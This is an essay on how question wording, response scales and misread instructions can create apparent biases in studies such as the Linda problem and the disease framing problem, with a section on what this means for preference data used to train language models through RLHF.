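# How question wording, response scales and misread instructions can make people look irrational, and what this means for preference data

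## What has to be true before an answer counts as irrational

Research on judgment and decision making studies how people estimate, predict and choose, and compares what they do with standards for doing it well, namely logic, probability theory and the axioms of rational choice. Since the early 1970s, a large part of this research has reported that people fail to meet these standards. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the research programme known as heuristics and biases, in which participants typically read a short problem and most of them give an answer that breaks a textbook rule. Economists took up the results, and several governments based policies on them. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018), a psychologist and long-standing critic of the programme, counts some 175 named biases on Wikipedia.

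Critics mainly reply that some of these errors come from the question rather than the person. Some errors shrink or vanish when researchers reword the problem, change the response scale or make sure that people have followed the instructions, while others persist. The difference matters most when someone wants to override a judgment, meaning to discard, discount or correct it as biased. After an Alaskan jury awarded $5.3 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1994, Exxon paid for studies of mock juries and then argued on appeal that jurors generally cannot do what the law requires of them in such cases. AI developers now face a similar issue because they train and test their models on people's ratings and comparisons.

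An elicitation is the whole procedure that produces an answer: the question, the options, the scale, the instructions and any payment. An elicitation artifact is a pattern in the answers that comes from that procedure and not from the judgment or preference it was meant to measure.

### The premises of a bias claim

Suppose a researcher puts question Q to someone, she answers R, and the researcher concludes that her judgment is at fault. That conclusion needs four premises:

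1. She answered R to Q.
2. She understood Q as the researcher did.
3. She could express her judgment faithfully in the response mode, the form that an answer had to take (a choice, a ranking, a rating, a sum of money).
4. A norm, such as a rule of probability, forbids R as an answer to Q.

Researchers can usually check what a respondent answered from the data. The other premises behind calling an answer irrational often go unstated, and they fail in many everyday cases. For example, a diner visits two restaurants in a week and tells a friend that the food was better at the first, yet on the comment cards she gives the first a 2 out of 5 and the second a 4. Anyone who knew this might call her inconsistent, since better food ought to get the better mark.

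Suppose a diner gives a €90 dinner 2 out of 5 and a €12 lunch 4, although she thinks the dinner was better. The dinner card may have asked "How was your visit?" after she had waited forty minutes for a table, while the lunch card asked only about the food. Or she may have grown up with German school marks, where 1 is the best, and skipped the line on the dinner card explaining that 5 was the best. In both cases she answered a different question from the one the analyst has in mind. She may also have understood the question but been unable to give her actual opinion, "very good", because the dinner card offered only "could be better" for 2 points and "perfect" for 5. If none of this happened, she may simply be rating each meal against its price, and the analyst is applying the wrong norm by expecting the better meal to score higher.

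The standard for a rational answer can be disputed even where the mathematics looks settled. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief in the "hot hand", the idea that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. They had 26 players take about 100 shots each and compared how often the players scored after a run of hits and after a run of misses. They found no reliable difference, concluded that shooting resembles coin tossing, and called the belief a cognitive illusion. Most researchers accepted this conclusion for three decades.

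Then Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed that the benchmark was wrong. If a researcher tosses a fair coin three times and notes every toss that follows a head, six of the eight possible sequences give something to note. The share of heads among the noted tosses is 0 in THT, HTT and HTH, 1 in THH and HHH, and 1/2 in HHT, for an average of 5/12. The average is below 1/2 because each sequence counts equally, so HHH, with two noted heads, gets no more weight than THT, with one noted tail. When the noted tosses are pooled, four out of eight are heads. In the same way, a player who hits half of 100 shots purely at random is expected to score less than half the time right after three hits in a row, so one who does score half the time after such runs is beating chance. After correcting for this bias, Miller and Sanjurjo found significant streak shooting in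 the 1985 data, with large effects.

Fans' belief in the hot hand may still be irrational. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) reanalyzes the same data and finds that the evidence against randomness comes from one of the 26 shooters, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. Ritzwoller and Romano also calculate that experiments of this size are too small to detect streakiness of a plausible strength, and they note that nobody has measured people's expectations in a form comparable with real shooting. So the argument that any belief in a hot hand is an illusion has lost its support, but people may still believe the hot hand is stronger than it is.

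### Noise that looks like bias

A single wrong answer is an error, but it doesn't establish a bias. Gigerenzer defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between the average judgment of a person or group and a true value or norm. Under the premises above, the discrepancy must also remain once the person has understood the question and can express the answer. Unsystematic error, or noise, scatters answers in all directions, so one might expect it to cancel out in an average.

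Random errors often don't cancel out on a bounded scale. Suppose the true answer is 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Eighty percent of respondents know this, and the other twenty percent tick numbers at random, which average 50. The group mean is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14. The group seems to overestimate almost threefold, though nobody believes the answer is 14. If the true answer were 95, the same people would seem to underestimate. Random responding, which is answering without regard to the content, pulls averages toward the middle of the scale, so it looks like a bias toward overestimating low values and underestimating high ones.

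Noise can mislead even when no respondent is careless. In a 1978 study, 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They put the rare causes too high and the common ones too low, and the researchers read this as two biases in the perception of risk. Gigerenzer attributes it to regression toward the mean. Whenever two quantities correlate imperfectly, predictions of one from the other lie closer to the average than the values they start from. If he is right, the pattern should flip when one predicts actual deaths from the estimates instead of the reverse, and in a replication with 45 participants it did. Causes that people put at 10 to 100 deaths a year killed roughly 50 to 500, so people now seemed to underestimate rare risks. The flip shows that noise is enough to produce the original pattern, but it does not rule out some real distortion as well, since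 any imperfect correlation will produce such a flip.

### What participants take a question to mean

The premise about understanding is harder to satisfy than it looks, because listeners infer much more than the literal meaning of the words. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He sorts these expectations into four groups. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), say nothing false or unfounded (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). People have similar expectations when they work together. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

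These expectations let speakers convey things they never say. For example, a driver standing beside his stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. Her reply would be irrelevant unless she thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver infers that she does. Grice calls such an inferred message an implicature. He notes that a speaker can cancel one, as the passer-by would by adding that the garage may have closed down.

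Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, applied this to laboratory research. He argued that participants assume what the researcher says is relevant, truthful, informative and clear, as they would with anyone else. But the researcher may be supplying information precisely because it is useless, or asking about things that do not exist. Participants have no reason to suspect this, so they work hard to find the point of what they have been given. Bless, Strack and Schwarz (1992), in *The Informative Functions of Research Procedures*, add that standardization makes the problem worse. Every participant gets the same words and nobody may explain them, so people infer meaning from small cues such as the previous question or the numbers on a scale.

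One of the best-known biases is the neglect of base rates, such as the make-up of a group, when judging an individual. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky told participants that psychologists had interviewed and tested a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or the reverse, and had written a short description of each person. One described a man with no interest in politics who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants thought he was very probably an engineer, and their estimates were about the same whichever profession was in the majority, although the make-up of the group should have affected them. Schwarz points out that in the instructions the researchers not only named psychologists as the source but also said that a panel of experts had done the same task very accurately, and promised a bonus for coming close to the experts' estimates. A participant could reasonably conclude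 that they were meant to rely on the description. Schwarz and three colleagues tested this by rerunning the task with 30% engineers. Participants put the chance that the man was an engineer at .76 on average when they were told that a psychologist had written the description, and at .40 when they were told that a computer had drawn the same sentences at random from a file.

This large drop has two possible explanations. Participants may have stopped assuming that the experimenter vouched for the description. Or they may have judged, reasonably, that randomly drawn sentences portray a man less well than a psychologist's summary does, in which case the drop reflects how they weighed the evidence and has little to do with the logic of conversation. Under either explanation, the .76 is a poor measure of how much people neglect base rates when nobody has steered them toward the description.

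The work on response scales is cleaner because the researcher did not mean the cue to convey any information. A sample of German adults rated how successful they had been in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points were numbered 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the lower six, compared with only 13% when they were numbered −5 to +5. Follow-up experiments traced the gap to how people read "not at all successful". They took it to mean an absence of notable success beside a 0 and outright failure beside a −5, so the two groups were in effect answering different questions.

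In another study, people reported their daily television viewing. Among those whose options started at "up to half an hour", 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". The question was clear, but people couldn't add up their viewing from memory, so they took the middle of the scale as the typical amount and placed themselves around it. The effect disappeared when the researchers cancelled the implicature, in Grice's terms, by telling participants that the study was a trial of the response options themselves, or by telling students that the scale came from a survey of the elderly.

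People can give meaningful answers even when asked about something that doesn't exist. Bless and colleagues describe an experiment in which German students gave their opinion of an "educational contribution" that the researchers had made up. Support averaged 4.7 on an eight-point scale after a question about the money the Swedish state pays its students, and 2.8 after a question about American tuition fees. The averages would not have differed like this if the students had been answering at random, which is how earlier survey researchers had explained such replies from people with no opinion ("non-attitudes").

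### The opposite error

Explaining away a real bias as an artifact is as much a mistake as taking an artifact for a real bias. It is an easy mistake to make, because someone defending a wrong answer can almost always find a reading of the question that makes it right, and nobody can prove afterwards that the participant did not have that reading in mind. Schwarz says that broken conversational norms are not the only source of judgmental bias.

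The defence that people misread the question can be tested. If a misreading causes the error, the error should disappear once researchers remove the misreading. It should also be concentrated among people who fail a comprehension check, a question that tests whether they understood the task. If people who pass the check make the error as often as those who fail it, the defence has failed. The long dispute over the Linda problem, in which most people rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, concerns this kind of evidence.

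An error that disappears under a new wording was not necessarily a misunderstanding, because the new wording may have made the problem easier. In an example from Gigerenzer, 10% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. Most people cannot work out how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. The problem is nearly trivial when stated in counts. Of 100 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, while 9 of the 90 healthy people also test positive, so the answer is 9 in 18. In a study of 160 gynecologists, 21% solved a problem of this type about mammograms, and 87% did after learning to convert percentages into counts. Gigerenzer takes this as evidence that the human mind handles probability well when the format suits it. But about four in five of these doctors got the problem wrong in the percentage format.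 They had presumably understood the question but lacked a way to do the calculation.

### From people's choices to a model's rewards

AI developers also draw inferences from answers, on a much larger scale and mostly by formula. They hire annotators, people who rate, compare or label material, to pick the better of two language model answers to a prompt. A collection of such choices or ratings is called preference data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a public dataset, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the click does not record whether the reason was the correct name or the cautious advice.

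Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such clicks to train a language model. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. They then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score, to predict which answers annotators prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Comparisons are popular because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

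As of 2026, Liu and colleagues still describe RLHF as a central method for aligning language models with human preferences, alongside several newer variants. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human annotator with another model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result without human judgment. People's comparisons are also used to evaluate models in public "arenas", where users vote between two models' answers.

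To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. An instruction that makes annotators equally more generous to all answers therefore does no harm in a comparison, but one that changes the criteria they use to compare answers does.

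Suppose 70% of annotators choose A when the question is "Which answer is better?" Solving the formula for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. If the developer changes the question to "Which answer would you rather receive?" and 60% choose A, the difference becomes ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. The inferred advantage of A falls by about half, even though the answers are the same.

The smaller reward gap shifts the trained model less toward A. At the exact optimum of the usual training objective, the model's odds of producing A instead of B are its original odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With τ at 0.5, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by about 5.4 and a gap of 0.41 by about 2.3.

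We also can't tell from the 60% alone what caused it. The new question may have brought out a different and perfectly sound preference, or annotators may have misread it. Or the question may not have changed anyone's opinion. Half of the annotators may have clicked at random, choosing A 50% of the time, while the rest still chose it 70% of the time, which averages to 60%. The reward gap is 0.41 in every case.

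## The Linda problem: do people misread "and" and "probable"?

The best-known test of whether people follow the rules of probability concerns a fictitious woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students this sketch and asked them to rank eight statements about her by probability. The statements included "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and ...". Between 80 and 90% of participants ranked the longer statement as more probable.

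Their ranking breaks the conjunction rule, which holds for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. This holds whatever one believes about Linda, so researchers can call it an error when people rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", even without knowing how probable either statement is.

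Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. They had 88 other students rank the same statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and 85% put feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. That ranking is reasonable for resemblance, because a fitting detail improves the match, but an extra detail can never make a statement more probable. The error appeared in every group they tested, including doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. When they cut the list down to the two critical statements, 121 of 142 students (85%) still chose the longer one.

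Most critics accept the rule but doubt that participants understood the question as the researchers did. They suggest that participants may have misread "bank teller", "probable" or "and".

### "Bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist"

If someone says that one of her cousins is a teacher and the other is a teacher and a football coach, listeners will assume that the first one does not coach. Participants may read the list about Linda the same way and take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, neither statement includes the other, so the conjunction rule does not apply.

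Tversky and Kahneman tried to block this reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the short statement. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999), which reviews such rewordings, reports that the error rate fell from 89% to 57%. Another team used nearly the same phrase and saw a drop from 77% to 56%. The other results in the review vary widely. Errors fell from 75% to 21% with one "may or may not be active" wording, though that version also asked what would be true of Linda in ten years. Another experiment with a similar phrase found no support for the misreading.

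Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, asked 61 participants, after they had done the task, which of four interpretations of the bank-teller statement they had used. Of the 32 who had made the error, 16 said they had understood it to mean "whether or not she is active". By this count, only these 16, or 26% of the whole sample, committed a fallacy. But participants who had noticed their mistake may have chosen an interpretation that excused it, so the true figure could be higher.

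### "Probable" as "plausible"

In everyday use, "probable" can mean credible or plausible, and a story often becomes more plausible with detail. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that Linda's description pushes people toward these meanings. Someone who applies the conjunction rule can ignore the description, but participants expect the information they get to be relevant, as Grice's account of conversation predicts.

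In a study of what people take "probability" to mean, 18 students in Munich explained the Linda problem to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Fifteen of them had made the conjunction error. Only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had erred gave no mathematical paraphrase. This shows that people had no clear mathematical concept in mind, but it doesn't excuse all of their answers. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", and it is hard to see how it could be more possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

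In a second experiment, participants first used the description to rate how typical Linda was of each group, then ranked the statements by probability. People don't expect to be asked the same question twice, so participants should have taken "probable" to mean something other than "typical". Errors fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among participants who thought aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer have no explanation for the larger drop.

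### Betting on the answer

Asking people to choose a bet avoids the word "probable". Whatever they take that word to mean, they should prefer the bet that wins more often. When Tversky and Kahneman asked participants which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller.

They also offered participants $25 if a sequence they picked appeared somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, although GRGRRR is RGRRR with a G in front, so it cannot appear unless RGRRR does too. Even here, participants may have misread the task and thought that only the numbers of greens and reds counted, not their order. On that reading, the longer sequence was the better bet, with a probability of 0.082 in six rolls against 0.041 in five.

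*On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) used real-world predictions instead. One statement was that smoking among Texas adolescents would fall by at least 15% by a certain date, and the other was that the state would raise its cigarette tax by a dollar a pack and smoking would fall by that amount. People favored the second statement over the first as often when they chose which to bet on as when they judged probability. So confusion about "probable" cannot explain the error in these problems, even though betting had reduced it in the Linda problem.

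But people may misread the tax example in yet another way. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, suggest that people read the "and" as "and therefore", and judge how likely smoking is to fall if the tax goes up. The probability of a fall given a tax rise can exceed the overall probability of a fall. In a German version, 64 of 80 students made the conjunction error. When asked which of four paraphrases best matched their understanding, 35 of those 64 chose one with "and then", "and therefore" or an explicit cause.

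In the same data, 35 of the 37 students (95%) who chose a temporal or causal paraphrase had made the error, compared with 29 of the 43 (67%) who chose the plain "and". Students who misread "and" were more likely to err, but most of the others erred too. The 67% may be somewhat too high, because the "plain" option repeated the original sentence and a student with a causal reading could have picked it.

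Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, had already tried to close this gap by telling participants that a bet on two events wins only if both happen. Participants could put money on a single event, on that event together with a second one, or on the first event without the second. Money on either of the last two options is wasted, because a bet on the single event wins whenever they do. By this strict standard, violations averaged 76%. By a looser standard, which required significantly more money on the two events together than on the single event, participants showed the fallacy in only two of five tasks.

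### Counting women instead of ranking statements

The error nearly disappears in some versions that ask for numbers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women in an opinion poll who shared Linda's features, and asked how many of them were bank tellers, feminists, and both. None of the 20 students in Munich and only 3 of the 23 in Salzburg broke the rule. They argue that "how many" has a much clearer meaning than "probable".

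However, this version replaces probability with frequency, ranks with numerical estimates, and a single woman with a group of known size (a reference class). The change from ranks to estimates accounts for a good part of the difference in error rates. In the studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer review, people who estimated probabilities had an error rate about 30 percentage points lower than people who ranked them. One reason may be that ranks do not allow ties. Someone who thinks that any bank teller like Linda would also be a feminist should give both statements the same probability, but she has to rank one first. If such people chose at random, half of them would seem to err. Forced ranking therefore cannot produce an 85% error rate unless people break ties by resemblance.

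In *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008) separated the other two changes. Some participants read about "100 women who are like Linda" and others did not. Within each condition, participants ranked probabilities, estimated probabilities or estimated frequencies. The table shows the percentage who made the error.

| | Ranking probabilities | Estimating probabilities | Estimating frequencies |
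|---|---|---|---|
| No reference class | 71 | 68 | 60 |
| Reference class of 100 women | 74 | 33 | 31 |

Including a reference class halved the errors among people who gave estimates, whether the question asked about probabilities or frequencies. Asking about frequencies did not by itself make a significant difference.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer had found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, 67% of participants erred when the question kept the word "probability" and mentioned a group of 200 women, but only 16% erred when it asked for frequencies without giving the size of the group. The wording probably explains the conflict. Their probability question mentioned the 200 women but then asked about Linda herself, whereas Neace and colleagues asked about a randomly chosen woman out of the 100. Participants answered Hertwig and Gigerenzer's frequency question in the form "__ of __", so they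 had to supply the missing total themselves. Neace and colleagues tested such blanks separately and found that they cut errors from 56% to 36%. In both laboratories, people did better when the question or the answer form made them think of one definite set of women.

Errors fell by half in a version that kept the word "probable", which weakens the idea that frequencies help by clarifying that word. As with the medical tests restated in counts, the new format seems to make the problem easier. It does not seem to teach people the rule, since participants who estimated frequencies mentioned it less often in their explanations than those who judged probabilities.

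### One statement per person

The rates above all come from people who judged both statements. Researchers can also give each statement to a different group and compare the averages. This rules out the "not a feminist" reading, because nobody sees both statements. Tversky and Kahneman found the effect in this design too. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, cites average ranks of 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

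A person who sees both statements and ranks them the wrong way round contradicts herself. When each person sees only one, the comparison shows only that the groups' average ratings are inconsistent, not that any individual is. Critics add that each question brings its own context to mind. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum showed that separate groups can rate the number 9 as larger than the number 221, presumably because people compare 9 with other single digits and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Those ratings don't show that people can't tell which number is larger.

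Hertwig and Gigerenzer demonstrated the difference by asking how many of the 2,000 words in four pages of a novel have seven letters and end in "ing", and how many have seven letters with "n" in the sixth place. The second set includes the first. Separate groups gave average estimates of 425 for "ing" and 212 for "n", which breaks the rule. A group that saw both questions gave 282 and 457, and only 26% of its members broke the rule.

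Kahneman and Tversky preferred to show each item to a separate group because seeing both gives people a clue to the conjunction rule. This design shows how people judge a description when nothing prompts them to compare it with a broader one, as often happens outside the laboratory. But it cannot show that people would reject the rule when it is apparent.

### "And" as "or": an adversarial collaboration

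Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting everyone who is either. "Bank tellers and active feminists" could likewise mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. The original statement about Linda does not allow this reading, since it describes one woman who is both. But the reading is possible in a version Kahneman and Tversky used in 1996. They asked separate groups how many of 1,000 women like Linda were "bank tellers" or "bank tellers and active feminists", and estimates were higher for the second phrase. Ralph Hertwig repeated the experiment in Munich and got an average of 132 for the first phrase and 337 for the second. A third group, asked about "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", gave an average of only 125.

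Kahneman thought that the new phrase pushed people toward the right answer. Instead of exchanging critiques, he and Hertwig agreed to an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design experiments to settle their dispute. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) describe the method and its results. They recommend that the arbiter record in advance what each side predicts and how it would interpret an unwelcome result, that each side be allowed to add one experiment after the first, and that all parties publish together, with separate discussions if they still disagree.

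The main test was the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the effect because it can hardly mean "or", while Kahneman expected the effect to remain because people would still judge by resemblance. Each group of participants saw one description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. They also did this for James, a rebellious college dropout from a Bohemian family, with "Republicans" as the unlikely description and "artists" as the likely one.

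In Experiment 1, each participant also judged one unrelated filler item, such as "high school teachers". The conjunction effect appeared for Linda with "and" and "and are", as Kahneman had predicted, and also with "who are", which neither man had expected. It did not appear for James. Hertwig then proposed Experiment 2, which had no filler items. As he had originally predicted, the effect disappeared with "and are" but remained with "and". For Experiment 3, Kahneman asked for five filler items and a ranking before the estimates. Both phrases then produced the effect for both characters.

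The results did not fully support either side. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one of several causes, and pointed out that the filler items had lowered the estimates for bank tellers but barely changed those for the conjunction. Kahneman called the result of Experiment 2 a complete surprise. He suggested that people read an item more analytically when they have nothing to compare it with.

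Two decades later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 people online. The study left out filler items, so it most resembles Experiment 2. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

| | Linda: bank tellers | Linda: "and" | Linda: "and are" | James: Republicans | James: "and" | James: "and are" |
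|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (one filler item) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| Experiment 2 (no filler items) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| Experiment 3 (five filler items) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| 2021 replication (no filler items) | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the effect returned with both phrases and was nearly the same size with each. This contradicts Experiment 2 and counts against the "or" reading. For James, neither phrase produced the effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that this is because he fitted his stereotype less well. Participants thought that 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 men like James were artists. This explanation would fit Kahneman's theory, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data.

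Some people do read "and" as "or", though. Hertwig and colleagues asked 59 people in Berlin to estimate how many of 100 women were "bank tellers and active feminists", and then to shade the group they had meant in a diagram of two overlapping circles. Fourteen of them (24%) shaded both circles entirely, and their average estimate was 59. The other 45 shaded the overlap and averaged 10, not significantly different from another group's average of 7 for bank tellers. The quarter who misread "and" produced the whole effect. This misreading is a serious problem for studies that join two plural nouns and compare averages, but it cannot explain the original result.

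### Payment and discussion

In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the two-statement version to 361 students. The students answered alone or after discussing it in pairs or trios. Some could earn $4 for the correct answer, while the rest got $2 whatever they answered.

| Error rate (%) | Alone | In pairs | In trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for a correct answer | 58 | 48 | 26 |
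| $4 for a correct answer | 33 | 13 | 10 |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the error is not a serious concern for economics, since people usually have something at stake and can ask others. But the paid participants also learned that a correct answer existed, which strongly hints that the question is about logic rather than Linda's personality. The payment may have made them think harder, or the hint may have clarified what the question meant. Discussion can likewise correct either a misreading or a reasoning mistake. It corrected fewer errors than it could have. If a trio failed only when all three members would have failed alone, the error rate would be about 20% (0.58³) without payment and about 4% with it. The actual rates were 26% and 10%.

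### How much of the error is an artifact

In the standard ranking task, a third to a half of the errors are probably artifacts of the wording. Adding "whether or not" reduced the error rate from 89% to 57%, and asking for a bet reduced it to 56%. In another experiment that Hertwig and Gigerenzer review, telling participants to treat the task as a statistical problem lowered it by about 30 points. Each change removed roughly a third of the errors. The share may be larger, because half of those who erred in Dulany and Hilton's study said they had read "bank teller" in a way that would make their answer not an error.

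Misreading could explain an even larger share of the errors if different people misread different words, because most of these experiments fixed only one ambiguity at a time. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) addressed several at once in *The conjunction fallacy*. They asked which group would be largest among 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians: people with blond hair, people with blond hair and blue eyes, or people with blond hair who do not have blue eyes. The question avoids the word "probable", the third option makes people unlikely to read "blond hair" as "blond hair without blue eyes", and the "and" joins two features of the same person. Even so, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes, although most participants accepted that people with both features have blond hair.

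This remaining error counts as a bias by the definition used here, because people make it even when they appear to understand the question. But how often they make it depends heavily on the form of the answer. When Hertwig and colleagues asked 76 people to estimate the size of each Scandinavian group instead of picking the largest, only 17% broke the rule.

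## The disease problem: does "200 people will be saved" mean at least 200?

Critics of the Linda problem asked what people took "and" and "probable" to mean, and the disease problem raises the same question about a number. The disease problem is the best-known example of a framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine that the United States expected an unusual disease to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs against it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

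| Version | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

The programs are the same in both versions, because if 200 out of 600 people survive, 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Either choice is defensible, since a dislike of gambling with lives is a matter of taste. But a preference between options should not depend on how someone describes them, a rule known as description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman explained the violation with prospect theory, according to which people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose.

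Each participant saw only one version, so nobody openly contradicted themselves. But if 72% of people would take the sure program in one version and only 22% in the other, at least 50% would switch between them. Careless answers cannot explain the gap between the two figures, because random responding pulls both toward 50% and narrows it.

Later studies found smaller gaps, but the effect is well established. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that across more than 40 studies with similar problems, 63% of people chose the sure program when outcomes were described as gains and 41% when they were described as losses. It also cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries, whose result corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points if choices are centered on an even split.

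### The case for "at least"

In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) objects that the arithmetic works only if "200" means exactly 200. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least that many". Someone who says she has €20 for the taxi hasn't lied if she has €25.

If participants read the numbers as minimums, the sure program saves between 200 and 600 people in the lives-saved version, but between 0 and 200 in the deaths version. The gamble still saves 200 on average, because its description covers all 600 people. Anyone who wants to save as many people as possible should therefore take the sure program when the text mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths, which is what most people do.

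The instructions tell participants to assume that the figures are exact scientific estimates, but Mandel found that the "at least" reading was still common. In a 2014 experiment, he gave participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone and, after they had chosen, asked what the number in the sure option meant. Sixty-four percent answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least". With the original disease problem, 58% of those who read about lives saved and 54% of those who read about deaths answered "at least".

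How people read the numbers also depended on the context. When Mandel added that only 200 doses of vaccine would be available, 71% took "200" in the lives-saved version to mean at most 200, while 64% took "400" in the deaths version to mean at least 400. These readings are consistent, since saving at most 200 out of 600 people means losing at least 400. An earlier experiment that also explained the limited vaccine supply had found no framing effect, which fits Mandel's account.

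### Adding the word "exactly"

If the "at least" reading causes the effect, the effect should disappear when the text says "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". Mandel tested this. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure program in the lives-saved version and 26% in the deaths version, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points. But each group had only about 38 people, so the margin of error on the 16-point gap is about 22 points either way, and the result is compatible with either no effect or one as large as before.

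Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment online with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Mandel had relied mainly on ratings of how strongly people preferred one program, and his result did not replicate on that measure either. Uri Simonsohn, a colleague of Simmons and Nelson, had run the "exactly" version in his classes every year. Among the 250 participants from the two most recent years, 63% chose the sure program when it was described as saving exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting exactly 400 die.

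The effect also appears in German. In *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, Claus and Walch (2024) gave 52 students both versions of the war-zone problem, separated by unrelated tasks, with "exactly" before every number in the sure option. Of these students, 52% chose the sure option when it described lives saved and 35% when it described deaths, so some must have switched.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) tried to remove the ambiguity with training. According to DeKay's *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), participants learned to fill in whatever a description left out. Someone who has learned this should take "200 people will be saved" to imply that the other 400 will not, yet the framing effect persisted. This is stronger evidence against the ambiguity explanation than results from adding a single word, which people can overlook.

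### Why asking afterwards is weak evidence

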